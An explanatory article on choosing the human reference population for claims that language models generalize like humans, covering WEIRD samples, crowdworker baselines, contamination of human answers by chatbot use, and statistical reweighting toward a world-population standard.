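# Which human population should be the reference when a model is said to generalize like humans

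## What it means to say that a model generalizes like humans

A person, an animal or a program generalizes when it applies what it has learned from particular cases to new ones. Someone who has seen a few dogs recognizes a dog of an unfamiliar breed, and a program trained on labelled photographs labels a new photograph. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition, the transfer of "knowledge or skills from specific instances or exemplars to new contexts".

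Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, now do many tasks that psychologists designed for people. Researchers often report that a model answers, reasons or generalizes "like humans". Any such report compares the model's answers with those of particular people, and researchers disagree about which people those should be. The disagreement matters most where people in different places would answer the same problem differently.

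### Familiar and novel problems

A model can answer a test question correctly without generalizing if its training text contained the test, just as a student who has seen an exam in advance can answer from memory. Ilievski and colleagues cite an early finding that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, did surprisingly well on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) published before its release and much worse on later ones, because material from the older tests had leaked into its training data. Researchers who want to measure generalization therefore look for novel items, meaning problems unlike any the person or model has seen before.

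How new a problem is depends on who is answering it. A puzzle in the style of a school intelligence test may be new to a farmer who left school at ten and routine for a university student. It is often hard to say how new a problem is to a model, because developers disclose little about their training data.

The number game, a task from the psychology of concept learning, shows generalization on a small scale. A participant sees one or more example numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges whether other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to the same concept. Both "even numbers" and "numbers below ten" fit these examples, so the judgements show whether the participant extends them by a rule or by similarity to the numbers shown. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 255 such sets of examples and compared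 its answers with existing human answers. After a single example, people accepted a mixture of nearby numbers and numbers that shared a rule, such as the multiples of five. The model kept to the number in the example and generalized only after further examples.

Newer models have replaced o1-mini, so the result is dated, but the design is typical in using one model, one set of problems and one set of people. At least nine participants judged each number, and the paper's main text calls them "humans" without reporting where they lived or what languages they spoke.

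### A claim about three things

A human baseline is the human result that researchers report beside a model's result on the same test. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect one when tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence. A large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The evaluators then calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

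This procedure still requires someone to choose the reference population. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education because, they argue, real work calls on abilities that formal education usually hones. Readers may find it unreasonable to exclude all adults without that schooling, but the choice is explicit, so they can argue with it.

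Their protocol measures whether a system is at "human level", which is a claim about scores. Humanlike generalization means extending what is known to novel items as people do, including their errors and disagreements. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic but is not humanlike, because it does not make the mistakes that people make. To test for humanlike generalization, researchers have to compare the whole spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. This is the only comparison available on a moral dilemma or in the number game, where no answer is officially correct.

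So the claim relates a model, a set of problems and a population, and one can write it as a distance:

d(model, population; problems)

The distance is zero when the model gives each answer as often as the people do, and it grows as the two sets of answers diverge. The reference population is the group of people whose answers go into the second place. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on fitting models to people who disagree, write the ideal case for a single question as

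P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y an answer and g the group. P_M is the probability that the model gives that answer, and P_H is the probability that a person in the group does. Total variation distance is a simple measure of how far a model falls short of this ideal. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities across all possible answers. With only two possible answers, it equals the gap between the model's and the group's probabilities of giving the first answer. One can average the distance over a set of problems. Other measures, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Bazigaran and Sohn used, would give different numbers but still require a population.

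Wu and Bodhwani insist that anyone who claims a model generalizes like humans must state "whose preferences define success". Many claims about language models have left this out. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, collects examples from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 claimed "human-level performance" on certain professional and academic tests, one paper described language models as "implicit computational models of humans", and another found that GPT-3 scored "similarly to human samples" on personality. Atari and colleagues argue that researchers who make such claims "need to specify which humans they are talking about".

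Some newer work addresses which humans serve as the reference. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting the results of AI tests, includes the question "which humans, under which conditions" whenever human performance is used as a reference. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models with published results from behavioural experiments, most of them on university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and states that "human" in its results means those populations. It adds that even a perfect match would show similarity only to a narrow slice of humanity, and that a model that didn't match the results might still resemble people elsewhere.

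The people tested, called the sample, are almost never the whole reference population, so their answers can differ from the population's for two reasons. The first is chance. If 70% of a population would choose some answer, the share in a random sample will typically be off by about 15 percentage points with nine people and about 1.5 with a thousand. The second is that the sample may come from only one part of the population, and testing more people from that part doesn't correct this. A thousand students from a single university give a precise estimate for students at that university. Researchers often use such a convenience sample, chosen because its members are easy to recruit.

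### WEIRD participants

Psychologists were debating narrow samples well before language models existed. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) described the usual participants as WEIRD, meaning from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. It cited an analysis of the top journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. In the leading social psychology journal, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. The paper estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times more likely to take part in a study than a random person from outside the West. These figures are about two decades old and describe psychology,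 not tests of AI, but researchers who use published psychology results as a human baseline are comparing models with the participants in those studies.

The choice of reference population would not matter if people everywhere gave the same answers. Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments that researchers had run in more than one population. They compared industrialized societies with small-scale ones, such as communities of foragers or subsistence farmers, then Western with non-Western industrialized societies, then Americans with other Westerners, and finally university-educated Americans with other Americans (or students with other adults, where only those data existed). They left out personality and personal values, which psychologists already expect to vary, and focused on what the field had largely assumed to be universal. They found substantial differences in visual perception,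 fairness, cooperation, categorization, spatial reasoning and moral reasoning, among others. They also found that WEIRD participants were often at the extreme end of the range, and called them "frequent outliers".

The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrow-like fins at their ends, is a well-known example of a difference between human populations. Researchers in the 1960s measured its strength in 16 societies. American undergraduates showed the largest effect, needing one line to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal. San foragers of the Kalahari were unaffected. A "human baseline" taken from the undergraduates would have wrongly predicted that the San see the illusion.

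In a finding closer to the number game, Henrich and colleagues report that Westerners sort objects more by rules and less by similarity than people in several other populations do. In Bazigaran and Sohn's comparison, the preference for rules over similarity was 0.9 for people and 1 for the model. The difference between populations may not carry over from sorting objects to judging numbers, but if it does, the human figure of 0.9 depends partly on who took part.

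The review acknowledges several limits. Large comparative studies were rare, the review takes no position on what causes the differences, and it expresses "little doubt" that a full count would find many similarities between peoples. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that psychologists recruit too narrowly but doubt that all the differences are deep. They suggest that people in different places may simply understand economic games differently. This objection affects the explanation for the differences more than the measurement of them. If two groups answer a question differently because they understand it differently, a model that matches one group will still fail to match the other. But it would then be a mistake to conclude that the groups reason differently, or that the model reasons like one of them.

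Henrich and colleagues also say that researchers may tentatively generalize from a narrow sample if they have good evidence that people vary little in what is being studied, or if the sample lies near the middle of the human range. The review gives reason to doubt that WEIRD samples usually lie there.

### An invented example with two groups

The numbers in this example are invented. Two groups of people, A and B, and a model each answer X or Y to two questions. One question is familiar to everyone and the other is new.

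| Invented data | Group A choosing X | Group B choosing X | Model choosing X | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar item | 80% | 78% | 79% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Novel item | 70% | 35% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.33 |

On the familiar item, the model is equally close to both groups. A researcher who had only that item could fairly call the model humanlike but could not tell which group it would follow on a new problem. The groups differ on the novel item, where the model is close to A and far from B.

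Suppose the researcher pools the two groups and reports one human average. If 90% of the pool comes from A, the average share choosing X on the novel item is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 35% = 66.5%, and the model is 1.5 percentage points away. If only 15% comes from A, the average is 40.25%, and the model is about 28 points away, even though its answers haven't changed. The first pool is dominated by A, roughly as Westerners dominated the psychology journals, while A's share of the second is close to the West's share of the world's population.

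Pooling can also make a model look better by hiding its errors about individual groups. The model's distance of 0.015 from the first pool is smaller than its distance from either group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an extreme case, also hypothetical, with two groups of equal size. In the first group 80% of people prefer an option, and in the second 20% do. When asked to answer for each group, the model gives 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The pooled average is 50% for both the people and the model, although the model is wrong by 0.6 about each group.

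The choice of problems can also hide a difference. On a test with nine items like the familiar one and one like the novel one, the model's average distance from B is 0.042, compared with 0.011 from A, and both figures look small. A long test with few novel items can therefore make a model appear to match every population.

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the reference population. Some consider an easily recruited sample good enough, at least for many problems, and audits of human baselines show that such samples are common. In the example, the sample would probably come from group A, and the model would count as humanlike. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object to comparisons with whoever is "easy to get" and want to measure AI systems against the whole world population, in which people like B might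 well be the majority. Others would choose the population according to the system's purpose, so developers of a system for B's schools or hospitals would compare it with B. Researchers could also report a range of populations instead of a single reference. In the example, the range runs from 35% to 70%, and the model falls inside it, near A's end. How much the choice matters depends on how much real populations differ, both on unfamiliar reasoning problems and on moral dilemmas such as those in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

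## The view that an easily recruited sample is good enough

Many researchers who compare a model with people recruit them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Prolific, websites where anyone can pay strangers, called crowdworkers, to do short tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, 162 Prolific workers in the United Kingdom and the United States supplied the human ratings. Each had at least 200 earlier submissions on the site and an approval rate of at least 95%. The paper describes this population as "not globally representative" but "a standard and reliable pool for English-language crowd-sourcing studies".

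Low cost helps explain the practice. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid American crowdworkers $1.25 each for a five-minute survey, so 50 participants cost them $62.50 before any platform fees.

Other researchers reuse published results instead of recruiting participants. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents reproduce the findings of classic experiments from 1946 to 2007. Apart from one group in an American public park, the original participants were university students, mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands. The paper warns against reading a good score as "universal human alignment".

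### Audits of human baselines

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They checked each baseline against a list of recommendations drawn from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI systems. In their plain-language summary, they write that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies test too few people or give the people and the AI effectively different tasks, but a researcher could correct both faults and still test only Americans.

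*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit of a related practice, human annotation. It covers 2,667 tasks, from 1,603 papers on language processing, in which people labelled, rated or wrote text. The team used a language model to extract the details, after checking on 41 papers that it agreed with carefully settled human labels about as often as two human readers agreed with each other. Papers reported how they recruited people for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported their language proficiency for only 24.0%. Studies that used people to evaluate a model's output reported less than studies that used them to build a dataset. Human-performance baselines were rare in the collection, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how studies with such baselines report their participants. The percentages may also overstate how often the field reports these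 details, since the keyword search favoured papers that emphasised human annotation.

Some reporting standards now address the gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires evaluators who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited. These details would at least let readers see which people a model resembles.

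### The people behind two generalization tests

Compositional generalization means combining known parts in new ways. A child who knows "skip" and "backwards" can understand "skip backwards" the first time they hear it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested this with an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles, and others were instructions, such as "repeat the previous circle three times". Participants studied 14 examples and then had to produce the circles for 10 new phrases.

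Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and excluded five who missed at least two attention-check questions. The other 25 gave the rule-following answer 80.7% of the time overall, and 72.5% of the time on phrases that needed a longer answer than any in the examples. A second group of 30 American crowdworkers, one of whom was excluded, guessed the meanings of seven phrases without seeing any examples. This task had no correct answer, so it showed what people tend to assume about a new language.

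Lake and Baroni trained the model, a small neural network, on 100,000 artificial tasks of the same general kind. It gave the rule-following answer 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure. But its training had also included typical human errors, at approximately the rates found in the sample, so the crowdworkers were part of the training target as well as the standard of comparison. For the open-ended task, Lake and Baroni trained the model on the answers of 23 or 24 participants at a time and tested how well it predicted the other participants' answers. This is a sound check that the model hasn't just memorized individuals, but everyone it predicted came from the same pool as the people it was trained on.

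The sample was also small. Eighteen of the 29 participants (62%) translated each word into exactly one circle, and the model did so in 66% of its responses. Chance alone would typically move the human figure by about nine percentage points in a sample this size.

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that don't involve language. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For the second version, described in *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) recruited a much larger panel of 407 people, who attended 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. Most sessions took place in a conference room in San Diego, with up to 34 people working separately at computers. Participants received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved, so the attendance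 payments alone came to at least $59,000. Chollet and colleagues describe the testers as non-experts from the general public, with varied occupations, but don't say how they found them.

This was much better than the first version. Only two people had tried that version's private evaluation tasks, and they scored 97% and 98%, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For a related set of puzzles, *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) used 204 participants from Mechanical Turk and 211 from Prolific. The newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), again relies on local volunteers, who come to a test centre in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays.

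### Shared cognition

The most ambitious defence of these samples is that people everywhere share the same basic cognition, so almost any group of adults will do. The ARC-AGI tests depend on a similar idea. Their designers try to require only "core knowledge", which they regard as innate. It consists of simple geometry, counting small numbers, and knowing that objects persist and that some things act towards goals. The tasks are meant to require neither language nor facts learned at school.

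The San Diego panel provides some support for this view. Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant relationship between performance and any background factor they recorded for all participants, including occupation, programming skill and experience with mathematics. They infer that the puzzles measure general problem-solving. However, their survey could detect only differences among the participants, so it can't show how people with little schooling, or little experience of computers, would have done.

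Lake and Baroni have a different kind of support, because two of the habits behind their participants' errors, giving each word one meaning and keeping meanings in the order of the words, are common across natural languages. This makes the habits less likely to be peculiar to Americans, but it doesn't show how many people elsewhere would follow them in this task. They also note that people need years of education to master some other forms of systematic generalization, such as mathematics and logic, and education varies enormously between populations.

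Even if the argument from shared cognition is right, it doesn't establish that people everywhere generalize alike, because two groups can have the same abilities and use them differently. Most adults can sort objects either by a rule or by overall similarity, and Henrich and colleagues reported differences in which method people prefer. The length illusion they described suggests that even basic judgments can differ between populations, since judging which of two lines is longer seems about as basic as cognition gets. Shared abilities are good evidence of what people elsewhere could do, but weaker evidence of what they would do when a problem allows more than one approach. For particular reasoning problems, cross-country replications can test directly whether people elsewhere respond the same way.

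### Mechanisms and existence claims

A narrower defence, often correct, is that many studies are about a mechanism and need only some competent humans. In the 1980s, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the systematic ability to combine known parts that human thought has. To answer them, Lake and Baroni needed to show this ability in some people and in a network. Twenty-five attentive Americans are enough to show it in people, even if they are unusual.

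For the same reason, such a study can legitimately exclude people who do badly. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared models with Prolific workers, using 40 native speakers for each of four languages, on applying the grammar of real languages to invented words. The researchers removed anyone who gave the expected kind of answer on less than half of the task. This is sensible if the question is what competent speakers do, but the average of those who remained would overstate how well speakers in general did.

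The human accuracy of 80.7% in Lake and Baroni's main task covers only participants who passed the checks. They dropped five of the 30 people, then 13% of the remaining responses because the participant hadn't mastered the study examples. If every excluded answer had been wrong, the figure would fall to roughly 59%. That is a worst case, and some of those people were probably just not paying attention.

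ARC-AGI-2's central claim about people is that humans can solve every task without special training, which requires only that some people can solve each one. Chollet and colleagues kept a candidate task only if at least two people had solved some part of it within their first two attempts. In the final evaluation sets, between two and ten people had attempted each task and at least two had solved it. That is good evidence that the tasks are solvable, even if all the solvers came from a narrow group. But it is compatible with most people failing, since a task that two people solved and eight did not would qualify.

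The averages from the same panel need more care. Participants solved 62% of all the test items they attempted during development, including many that the designers later discarded. For the final tasks, the average success rate per task was 75%. The second number is the score of the people who came to those sessions, on puzzles that had been filtered for solvability, but it could easily be quoted as the score of "humans" on ARC-AGI-2. A different population might score higher or lower, and we can't tell which from this panel.

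### Comparing models over time

A fixed sample is also useful for tracking progress. If researchers compare each new model with the same stored human answers, any change in distance from those answers comes from the model. Replacing the human sample every year would make the trend hard to interpret.

The resulting ranking holds only for that sample. In the earlier invented example, 70% of group A and 35% of group B chose X on the novel item. Suppose an older model chooses X 40% of the time and its successor 68%. The model's distance from A falls from 0.30 to 0.02, but its distance from B rises from 0.05 to 0.33. A laboratory that tracked only A would report progress towards human behaviour, while users in B would find the newer model less like them.

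The sample also has to stay fixed. Stored answers don't change, but new recruits from the same platform may differ from the old ones. Chollet and colleagues gave this as one reason for running their own panel. Other researchers had tested Mechanical Turk workers on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, but differences in participants, motivation, time limits and interfaces made the human results hard to interpret.

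### A first test for models

Defenders can also treat a convenience sample as a first test. A model that doesn't answer like American crowdworkers doesn't answer like people everywhere, so a cheap study can refute the broad claim before anyone pays for an expensive one. This reasoning holds if the mismatch is larger than chance would produce.

The result still applies only to the people tested, and an educated sample may be a hard standard for some abilities and an easy one for others. Romero and colleagues suggest that students who take PISA, an international school test, may be well above the world average in monitoring their own thinking and below it in customary knowledge. Comparing a model with these students could therefore understate how well it does relative to people worldwide on the first ability and overstate it on the second.

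### Experienced and self-selected participants

Crowdworkers have problems even as a sample of the countries they live in, and one is how much experience they have of taking part in studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the Prolific records of 408 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. These workers made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of about 1,750 each. They were all weekly ChatGPT users who had agreed to share their data, so the average for other workers may differ. A count of submissions doesn't show how often anyone had met a particular puzzle, but a person who has taken part in 1,750 studies has quite possibly seen the standard problems of reasoning research, which would then no longer be novel to them.

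Common recruitment rules make this worse. Requiring at least 200 earlier submissions screens out careless workers, but it also excludes every newcomer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) took its human baseline from 424 people in a Prolific pool of "AI taskers", who already had experience evaluating and testing models. New material helps protect against remembered answers, though probably not against general practice at strange online puzzles. Lake and Baroni invented their words and shuffled the meanings for each participant, and the ARC-AGI designers try to make every task unique.

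Crowdworkers also choose which studies to join, so a sample can differ from the pool it came from. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the same three countries without setting quotas. British workers made up 71% of the respondents but about 32% of the active workers in those countries. Within each country, respondents differed only modestly from the pool on most measured demographics, but workers with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented. Participants also differ between platforms. Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk participants were younger than their Prolific participants and more willing to give others advice about technology.

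A strict national sample is chosen at random from the whole population. Opt-in polls, like crowdwork, take whoever signs up, and some respondents give bogus answers. Mercer's study for the Pew Research Center, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), found that removing these respondents generally improves the data but no single method reliably solves the problem.

### Answers written with AI help

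If crowdworkers ask a chatbot for their answers, a comparison between a model and people becomes partly a comparison between two models. The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a fraction *a* of the supposedly human answers come from the model under test, or one that answers just like it. Then

measured distance = (1 − *a*) × true distance

A true distance of 0.33 would shrink to 0.327 if 1% of the answers came from the model, and to 0.165 if half did. This contamination makes models look more humanlike than they are.

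Measured rates of AI use vary widely. The newest and most direct evidence comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.00% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Although 68.4% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The study could have missed help from other AI services, which most of the workers also used. But the sample consisted of weekly ChatGPT users, who probably rely on it more than other workers do.

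Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 American participants on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for apparent AI use in at least one written answer, mostly because of signs such as pasted text. They couldn't confirm that the flagged answers came from AI, and the samples were small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Earlier estimates fell between these two rates. For example, Zulkey reported in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024) that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions.

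Programs that complete whole surveys without a person are a separate problem. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that such programs make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which Mechanical Turk was the exception, at 16%. The preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to detect AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The detection methods differ, so it is difficult to say which estimate is more accurate.

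Both platforms forbid workers from having AI complete tasks for them, although Prolific lets researchers allow it. In *Authenticity checks*, Prolific reports that its detector for AI-written text, introduced in May 2025, wrongly flagged only 0.6% of genuine answers in the company's own tests. Prolific added a check for automated participants in February 2026. The text detector covers only open-ended questions, but Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Many reasoning tests and nearly all moral dilemmas use those formats. Workers also risked little by breaking the rules, since researchers had paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which the study's instructions visibly prohibited AI.

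Some researchers think that careless use of the platforms explains the worst results. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Sulik criticizes an alarming study for analysing raw Mechanical Turk data without basic quality checks. This is a fair defence of online research in general, and a contamination rate of 1% on Prolific would barely affect most comparisons. But that rate is an average over more than 127,000 studies. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and a human baseline for a hard reasoning test is likely to be both long and well paid.

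Some baselines include AI help by design. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* allowed its participants to use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. We can't use such a baseline to tell whether a model generalizes like an unaided person, though it may be a reasonable standard for how people now work. Testing people in person, as the ARC-AGI panels did, makes it much easier to ensure that they answer without AI, but those panels drew nearly everyone from the area around one or two Californian cities.

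## The view that the whole world population is the right reference

Taken literally, the claim that a model generalizes "like humans" covers more than eight billion people. Romero and colleagues think the comparison should match the claim, and they want to measure AI systems against the whole world population.

One argument for this view is statistical. Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, point out that when an effect varies with people's backgrounds, nobody can interpret its average without knowing which population it refers to. The average from a group of participants describes only people like them. An author who writes "humans" without naming a narrower population has, by default, chosen the whole species.

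Another argument is that human scores from different tests aren't comparable. Experts in the relevant science average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and members of the public in San Diego averaged 75% on the final ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Hardly anyone in the world could match the experts, so these similar scores represent very different achievements. If evaluators knew how the whole world would do on each test, they could put both scores on one scale.

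Burnell and colleagues partly agree with this view, since they call it critical to sample widely. But by its standard, their sample of adults with an upper secondary education would support only a claim about educated adults.

### Sampling the world directly

Testing a random sample of the world's population would be the most convincing approach, and the sample needn't be enormous. A thousand randomly chosen people would give about as precise an estimate for the world as for a single country. Finding them would be hard, because there is no list of the world's population to draw names from. Researchers would also have to translate the problems, travel to remote places and test people who can't read.

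Sampling the whole world is expensive. Attendance payments alone came to at least $59,000 for the San Diego panel, which covered a single city. *The Benefits, Barriers, and Risks of Big-Team Science* recommends that researchers pool their resources for large studies, but warns that academic incentives and institutions developed around a different way of working. Governments do manage large international studies in schools. PISA, the international school test, examined between 4,500 and 40,000 students in each of 57 countries in its 2009 round, but it covers only 15-year-olds still in school.

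Online recruitment is much cheaper, but it misses everyone who doesn't use the internet. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that this is 2 billion people, or about 24% of the world population. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in cities compared with 63% in rural areas. Crowdwork sites reach even fewer people, because workers also need an account, a way to be paid and usually good English.

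People who are hard for researchers to reach may also answer differently. *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, a study of rhythm perception in 15 countries, found that students and online participants in non-Western countries were substantially more similar to Americans than non-students recruited in person there were. An online study could therefore include participants from 15 countries and still miss much of the variation.

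Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, tested whether people sacrifice more for those close to them than for distant acquaintances. Researchers had replicated this finding across countries and laboratories, and the team found it again in the United States. But in communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia where few people could read and resources were scarce, they found no independent effect of social distance on generosity. Their checks suggested that problems with the method couldn't fully explain the result.

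### Reweighting a sample

Statistical adjustment is the cheaper alternative. Post-stratification reweights a sample's subgroups to match their shares in a target population. The formula is

population rate = Σ (N_k × θ_k) / Σ N_k

where N_k is the number of people in group k in the target population, and θ_k is the rate that the researcher estimates for that group from the sample.

Suppose that 90% of a sample are university graduates, of whom 80% solve a problem, and that 40% of the other participants solve it. (These numbers are invented.) The raw success rate is

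0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 40% = 76%

If graduates make up only 15% of the target population, the reweighted rate is

0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 40% = 46%

A model that solves such problems 60% of the time is well below the first human baseline and well above the second, even though the model and the participants' answers are the same in both comparisons.

The adjustment makes the estimate less precise because it gives a few people much of the weight. In a sample of 100, the ten non-graduates would carry 85% of it. The typical sampling error would be about 4 percentage points for the raw rate and about 13 for the reweighted rate.

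It also assumes that the non-graduates who took part are like those who didn't. According to *Non-probability samples*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reweighting such a sample gives unbiased estimates for every trait only if everyone within a group is equally likely to take part. That is doubtful here, since a non-graduate who does puzzles on an English-language website is probably unusual among the world's non-graduates. If the true rate for non-graduates were 25% instead of 40%, the population rate would be about 33%, not the 46% the researcher estimated. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* notes that researchers can't test the key assumption behind such adjustments with the sample's own data.

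Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. If the sample contained only graduates, it would give no value of θ for anyone else. The researcher would know only that graduates contribute 0.15 × 80% = 12 percentage points to the population rate. The other 85% might all fail or all succeed, so the rate could be anywhere from 12% to 97%.

Kennedy and Gelman recommend a more elaborate version, multilevel regression and post-stratification, which helps when groups are small. It estimates each group's result partly from its own members and partly from the other groups, so that a handful of people don't determine the estimate alone. Kennedy and Gelman applied it to the personality scores of 8,665 Americans who had taken a test online. Only 34% were men, compared with 49% of the American population, and 60% were aged 13 to 25, compared with 20%. But the method still needs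 data from the groups that might differ. They write that if an effect probably differs between young adults and the elderly, a sample of undergraduates can't give the effect for the whole population.

### How Romero and colleagues estimate the world's success rate

Romero and colleagues try to fill the gap with language models, which they hypothesize contain a great deal of information about human populations. They start from five collections of questions with known human results and keep only the questions that need no pictures.

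| Collection | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-old students in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, a school test of mathematics and science | Students aged about 9–10 and 13–14, in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Mostly young people and students; about 75% of the original sample were in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a British health study | 168,415 people from a group recruited at ages 40–69 | 13 |
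| ReliabilityBench, a test set for language models | 189 residents of the United States and the United Kingdom | 401 |

Adults in poorer countries appear in these data only if they happened to take the ICAR tests.

Next, a language model rates what each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more and follow written rubrics from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They don't depend on who answered the question.

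A language model then estimates p, the probability that a person chosen at random from the world population would answer correctly. Romero and colleagues give the model a description of the test and the people who took it, along with the question, its answer and the observed success rate. In one example, 19% of the students correctly answered a PISA question about calculating a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers instruct the model to allow for differences in age, health and access to education, and for what people forget after leaving school, and to give a percentage for the world. They use five models from 2025 (GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3), and reword the prompts in 27 ways to see whether phrasing matters.

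Finally, they convert the estimate into a difficulty level,

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a question that 5% of the world could answer has level −log₁₀(0.05), or about 1.3. At 50% the level would be 0.3, and at 0.5% it would be 2.3, so each further level means that a tenth as many people succeed. The paper also uses an earlier formula that adds half a level when B = 10, which would put the 5% question at 1.8. Anyone who quotes a level therefore needs to say which formula produced it.

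A base of 10 didn't suit every kind of demand. Romero and colleagues compared the rubric ratings with the estimated success rates and found that one step up the scale for volume (roughly, how long a task takes) divided the success rate by about 32, while one step up the comprehension scales divided it by only 1.6. They propose a separate base for each kind of demand, so that the same level would mean the same rarity on every scale.

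### Testing the estimates

Nobody has observed p for the world, so Romero and colleagues tested the method where they knew the answer. They gave a language model the success rate of one subgroup, such as men or the students of one country, and asked it to estimate the rate for everyone who had taken the test. A useful baseline uses no model and assumes that everyone does as well as the subgroup. The correlation in the table measures how closely the estimated rates rise and fall with the real ones across questions.

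| Test | Average error with a language model | Average error with no model | Correlation with a language model | Correlation with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 points | not reported | 0.76–0.83 | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models reduced the error by roughly 40% to 55%. On TIMSS, three of the five did worse than using no model, the best reduced the error by less than one point, and all five had lower correlations than the subgroups' unadjusted results. The comparison is approximate because the no-model figures are averages across subgroups. Romero and colleagues expect better technology to close the gap between the two tests, and newer models may already do better. But TIMSS covers many countries, so it is closer than ICAR to the problem of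 estimating a world rate.

Even the good ICAR result comes from a fairly easy check. Members of the subgroup were also members of the full sample, so their results were already part of the full sample's success rate, and everyone in the full sample had taken the test. Estimating the world's rate means extrapolating to people who haven't. Small errors also matter more for hard questions. If the true rate is 5%, an error of three percentage points gives 2% or 8%, which correspond to levels of 1.7 and 1.1.

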